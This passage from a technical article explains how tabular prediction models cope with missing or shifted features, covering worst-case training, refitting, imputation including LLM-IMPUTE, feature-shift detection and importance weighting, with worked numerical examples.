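Cheng and colleagues report that ATLLM had 3% higher accuracy in classification and 5% lower error in regression than existing approaches, which included CatBoost, XGBoost and nine neural networks. ATLLM's advantage was most consistent when many columns were missing, while TabPFN v2 did very well when few were missing. Since the other models apparently trained only on complete rows, the comparison does not show whether the language model or the added rows caused the improvement. ATLLM also beat plain Llama3-8B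 on complete tables. Cheng and colleagues credit the added rows, but fine-tuning on labelled data could also explain this result if the plain model received only a prompt.

### Preparing for the worst deletion

Random hiding prepares a model for typical gaps. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead prepare a linear classifier for the most harmful ones. They assume that up to $K$ features of each row may turn into zeros. With the classes coded as $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, feature $j$ contributes $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ to the correct answer for row $i$. The loss for the row is

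$$\left[\,1 - y_i\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i + s_i\,\right]_+$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose three features contribute 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 2.0, so an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the same loss without $s_i$, counts no loss. With $K = 1$, the loss is 0.5, because only 0.5 remains without the largest contribution. Contributions of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 have the same total but no loss even then, so training favours weights that spread the evidence.

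Globerson and Roweis compared this method with an ordinary linear support vector machine on small training sets. With 50 training images of each of two digits, its error rose less as they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. With 50 training emails from a public spam collection, it made fewer errors even on complete emails. On a second collection, it made fewer errors until about 20 of 185 terms were missing, after which neither method did better than always giving the same answer. They chose $K$ on held-out rows with the same number of deletions as the test rows, so the choice relied on information about severity that a developer may not have.

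Such protection can increase error on clean data. If either feature in the linear example may be missing, the weights that minimize the worst-case MSE are 1.38 for both features. The MSE is then 1.53 whether one feature is missing or none. Ordinary weights give an MSE of 1.00 on complete rows and 2.00 when one feature is missing, which is better on average unless a feature is missing more than 53% of the time. Worst-case training is best suited to tasks where a single failure does great harm, or where an opponent chooses what to remove, as spammers do when they avoid telltale words.

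The computation also grows quickly. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 features, the program has about a million variables, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary method. A broken device that removes the same columns from every row is a milder case, but Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to solve it, so they fall back on trying every combination of columns. The number of combinations rises from 55 for losing two of 11 columns to more than ten billion for losing ten of 50.

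### Refitting on the columns that are left

Once the missing columns are known, the developer can delete them from the training table and fit a new model. This doesn't lower accuracy on complete rows, because the old model can still handle them.

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared three ways of handling missing features on 15 datasets. They trained decision trees on complete rows, then removed from the test rows the features that each tree used in its top two levels. Accuracy fell by 3.8% on average when they refitted the trees without those features, and by 8.7% when they kept the original trees and predicted the missing values from the other features. It fell by 13.0% with the method used by the decision-tree program C4.5, which sends the row down every branch and averages the results.

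They also compared refitting with predicted values for two other kinds of model. The last column gives the average difference as a percentage of accuracy on complete rows.

| Model | Datasets on which refitting did better | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 14 of 15 | 5.4 |
| Average of 30 trees | 12 of 15 | 5.5 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 15 | 2.6 |

The smaller advantage for logistic regression fits the earlier result that a linear model loses little if the software fills in the expected value.

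C4.5's method has a weakness when columns overlap. If two columns are identical, the tree may split on only one of them. When that column goes missing, averaging over the branches just returns the overall class shares, whereas a refitted tree would use the other column. This is a reason for caution about the averaging test proposed earlier for boosted trees, because averaging cannot use a column that the trees never split on.

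Refitting requires the old training rows, and it becomes laborious if different rows lack different features, because each pattern of missing features needs its own model. A table with 11 feature columns has 2,048 possible patterns. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost suggest storing models for the most important patterns and imputing for the rest. If one device fails for everyone, every row lacks the same features and a single new model is enough. Refitting should be easier with a tabular foundation model, since the user only has to delete the column from the context rows as well as the test rows.

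If none of the remaining columns can replace the lost one, the clinic's only options are to obtain the missing value another way or to decline to make a prediction.

### Estimating the missing value

Conditional imputation keeps the prediction model and adds a second model that estimates the missing feature from the others. Like refitting, it leaves predictions for complete rows unchanged. In Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's experiments, it did worse than refitting except on the datasets where the other features best predicted the missing ones, on which the two did about equally well. If several features are missing at once, the second model lacks some of its inputs. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost filled those inputs with means or most frequent values, which may partly explain why imputation did worse.

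When nothing predicts the missing feature, filling in its most common value can be worse than leaving it missing. In one of their examples, a feature $A$ has three values that occur in 30%, 40% and 30% of rows. Among rows with $B = 1$, 80% are positive if $A$ has the most common value and 10% if it has either other value. Filling in the most common value makes the tree predict "positive" for all rows with $B = 1$, although only $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 38\%$ of them are positive.

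#### LLM-IMPUTE

Cheng and colleagues propose LLM-IMPUTE for people who receive a trained model without its training data, and so can neither refit the model nor calculate the mean of a missing column. They describe the task and the features to a language model, ask for a realistic range for each feature, and then ask for one value within that range. A single request covers the whole table, so every patient gets the same value for a given column, as with mean imputation.

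They tested it with 11 prediction models on nine datasets and report an average improvement of about 5%. On the five classification datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points for CatBoost, 4.5 for XGBoost, 8.3 for the multilayer perceptron and 1.6 for TabPFN v2. Some combinations of model and dataset got worse. TabR, for example, lost 12.4 points on the electricity data.

However, the baseline was weak. It was each model's default treatment of missing values, which for most neural networks means filling in zeros, and the same paper found these defaults hardly better than random values. Mean imputation may work as well as LLM-IMPUTE. On the heart data, LLM-IMPUTE raised XGBoost's accuracy by 4.9 points over the default. In TabFSBench's comparison, apparently on the same data, mean imputation raised it by 4.7 points over the default with five columns missing. The two tests may have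 removed different numbers of columns, but a developer who ships the column means with the model probably has little need for LLM-IMPUTE. LLM-IMPUTE also has little information to use when column names carry no meaning, as in the jannis table.

### Finding a changed column without labels

A device that starts to report wrong values may be harder to notice than a missing column, especially if the true outcomes arrive months later. Kulinski and colleagues' tests for this compare how each feature depends on the others in the old and new data. One version takes a row, finds the most similar rows in both datasets while ignoring feature $j$, and compares their values of $j$. This version was slow and performed relatively poorly.

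A faster version fits a density model, such as a normal distribution or a neural network, to each dataset and compares how steeply the log density rises or falls along $x_j$. It relies on the identity

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{x}_{-j}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(\mathbf{x})$$

which holds because $p(\mathbf{x}_{-j})$ does not depend on $x_j$. One calculation of the right-hand side for all $j$ therefore covers every feature. The test statistic is the average squared difference between the old and new slopes.

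Suppose three sensors have normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, and the first starts to replay old data. With exact density models, the statistic is 8.5 for the first sensor and 2.4 for each of the others. The intact sensors also show a change because their readings are no longer correlated with the first sensor's. With only two sensors, both would have the same value, so nobody could tell from the readings which one was at fault.

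*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* uses a classifier instead. Its method, DF-Locate, works as follows:

1. Label every old row 0 and every new row 1.
2. Train a random forest to predict this label, and measure its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on old and on new rows) on held-out rows.
3. If the balanced accuracy is above 51%, remove the features that the forest relied on most.
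4. Repeat until the forest can no longer tell old from new or half of the features are gone.

After all the rounds, a final step selects the best stopping point to avoid flagging too many features as shifted. The stopping rule assumes that most features are intact.

A companion method, DF-Correct, replaces the values in the flagged columns with ones that a classifier cannot easily distinguish from old data. The new values are not necessarily the patients' true ones. If a hospital's patients really are older than those in the old data, DF-Correct could replace correct ages with false ones.

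### An alarm is not a loss

These tests measure how much the features have changed, which may be only weakly related to how much accuracy has changed. Suppose the target is $x_1$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ but has a weight of 0. The MSE stays at 1.00 if the sensor for $x_2$ replays old data, but rises to 3.00 if the sensor for $x_1$ does. Kulinski and colleagues' statistic is the same in both cases.

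Large datasets make alarms about harmless shifts more likely. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, describes how to set the alarm threshold for a classifier that tries to tell old rows from new ones, given equal numbers of each. If nothing has changed, each of its held-out predictions has a 50% chance of being right. With 200 held-out rows, 113 correct predictions (56.5%) are enough to raise an alarm with a false-alarm rate below 5%. With 20,000 rows, 50.6% is enough, and a shift that small may have little effect on the prediction model.

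Accuracy can rise after a real change, for example if a clinic starts to see more patients who are easy to classify. It can also fall without any alarm, as when a clinic raises its threshold for calling an artery diseased. The reliable way to check accuracy is to obtain some new labels. With 200 labelled cases and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a ten-point fall would be clear but a two-point fall would not.

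### Reweighting the old data

If the population has changed but the columns still mean the same, the developer may be able to adapt the model without new labels. Importance weighting uses the fact that an average over the new distribution $q$ equals a weighted average over the old distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[l(f(\mathbf{x}),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(\mathbf{x},y)\,l(f(\mathbf{x}),y)\big], \qquad w(\mathbf{x},y)=\frac{q(\mathbf{x},y)}{p(\mathbf{x},y)}$$

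Under covariate shift, $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ cancels from the ratio, and under label shift, $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$ does:

$$w(\mathbf{x})=\frac{q(\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathbf{x})} \ \text{ (covariate shift)}, \qquad w(y)=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \ \text{ (label shift)}$$

For covariate shift, the lecture estimates the weights with the same kind of classifier that detects a change. If the classifier gives a row probability $\rho$ of coming from the old data, the row's weight is $1/\rho - 1$. In the earlier ECG example, the share of patients with an abnormal trace rose from 40% to 70%. A patient with an abnormal trace therefore has about a 36% chance of coming from the old data and gets a weight of 1.75, while a patient with a normal trace gets 0.5. The developer then refits the model with these weights.

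Weighting helps mainly when the model is too simple to fit all patients well and must fit some better than others. It also makes the fit noisier, since 100 rows with these weights carry about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. It fails when the new rows have feature values in a range that contains no old rows, as in the earlier example where the cholesterol units changed.

Under label shift, the unknown is the new share of ill patients, $\pi$. In the ECG example, 72.7% of ill and 14.3% of healthy patients have an abnormal trace, and in the new data 50.5% of all patients do. Solving

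$$0.505 = 0.727\,\pi + 0.143\,(1-\pi)$$

gives $\pi = 0.62$, up from 0.44. The weights are then $0.62/0.44 = 1.41$ for ill patients and $0.38/0.56 = 0.68$ for healthy ones. The developer does not even have to refit. Multiplying the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for a patient with an abnormal trace by these weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a risk of 0.89, the correct value after the shift.

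#### Why weights cannot replace a lost feature

Both corrections fail when the ECG machine breaks and every patient has a recorded flag of 0. The covariate-shift weights are 0 for old patients with a flag of 1 and 1.67 for the others. Only 20% of those others were ill, so the estimated accuracy of answering "not ill" for everyone is 80% on the reweighted data, while the actual accuracy is 56%. The left-hand side of the label-shift equation is 0, which gives $\pi = -0.24$, but a share can't be negative.

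Both methods assume that part of the old relation between features and target still holds, but the failure changed both $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ and $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$. Even a model with the correct new risk would make the same prediction for every patient.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, examined 7,650 pairs of populations from three tabular datasets. Like WhyShift, it found changes in $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ to be more common than changes in $p(\mathbf{x})$ alone. It points to unrecorded variables as a complication that images seldom have. This may be one reason the label-shift methods in TableShift helped so little.

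Newer methods adapt a trained model using only unlabelled test rows. The method in *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both label and covariate shift, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on six datasets. But Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods assume the columns stay the same. He and Shi likewise object in *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* that earlier methods for tables do not fundamentally address feature shift.

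When a column is lost, the developer should also delete it from the old table before calculating any weights. If the patients are otherwise the same, the remaining columns have the same distribution in both datasets. Every weight is then 1, so importance weighting is the same as ordinary refitting.
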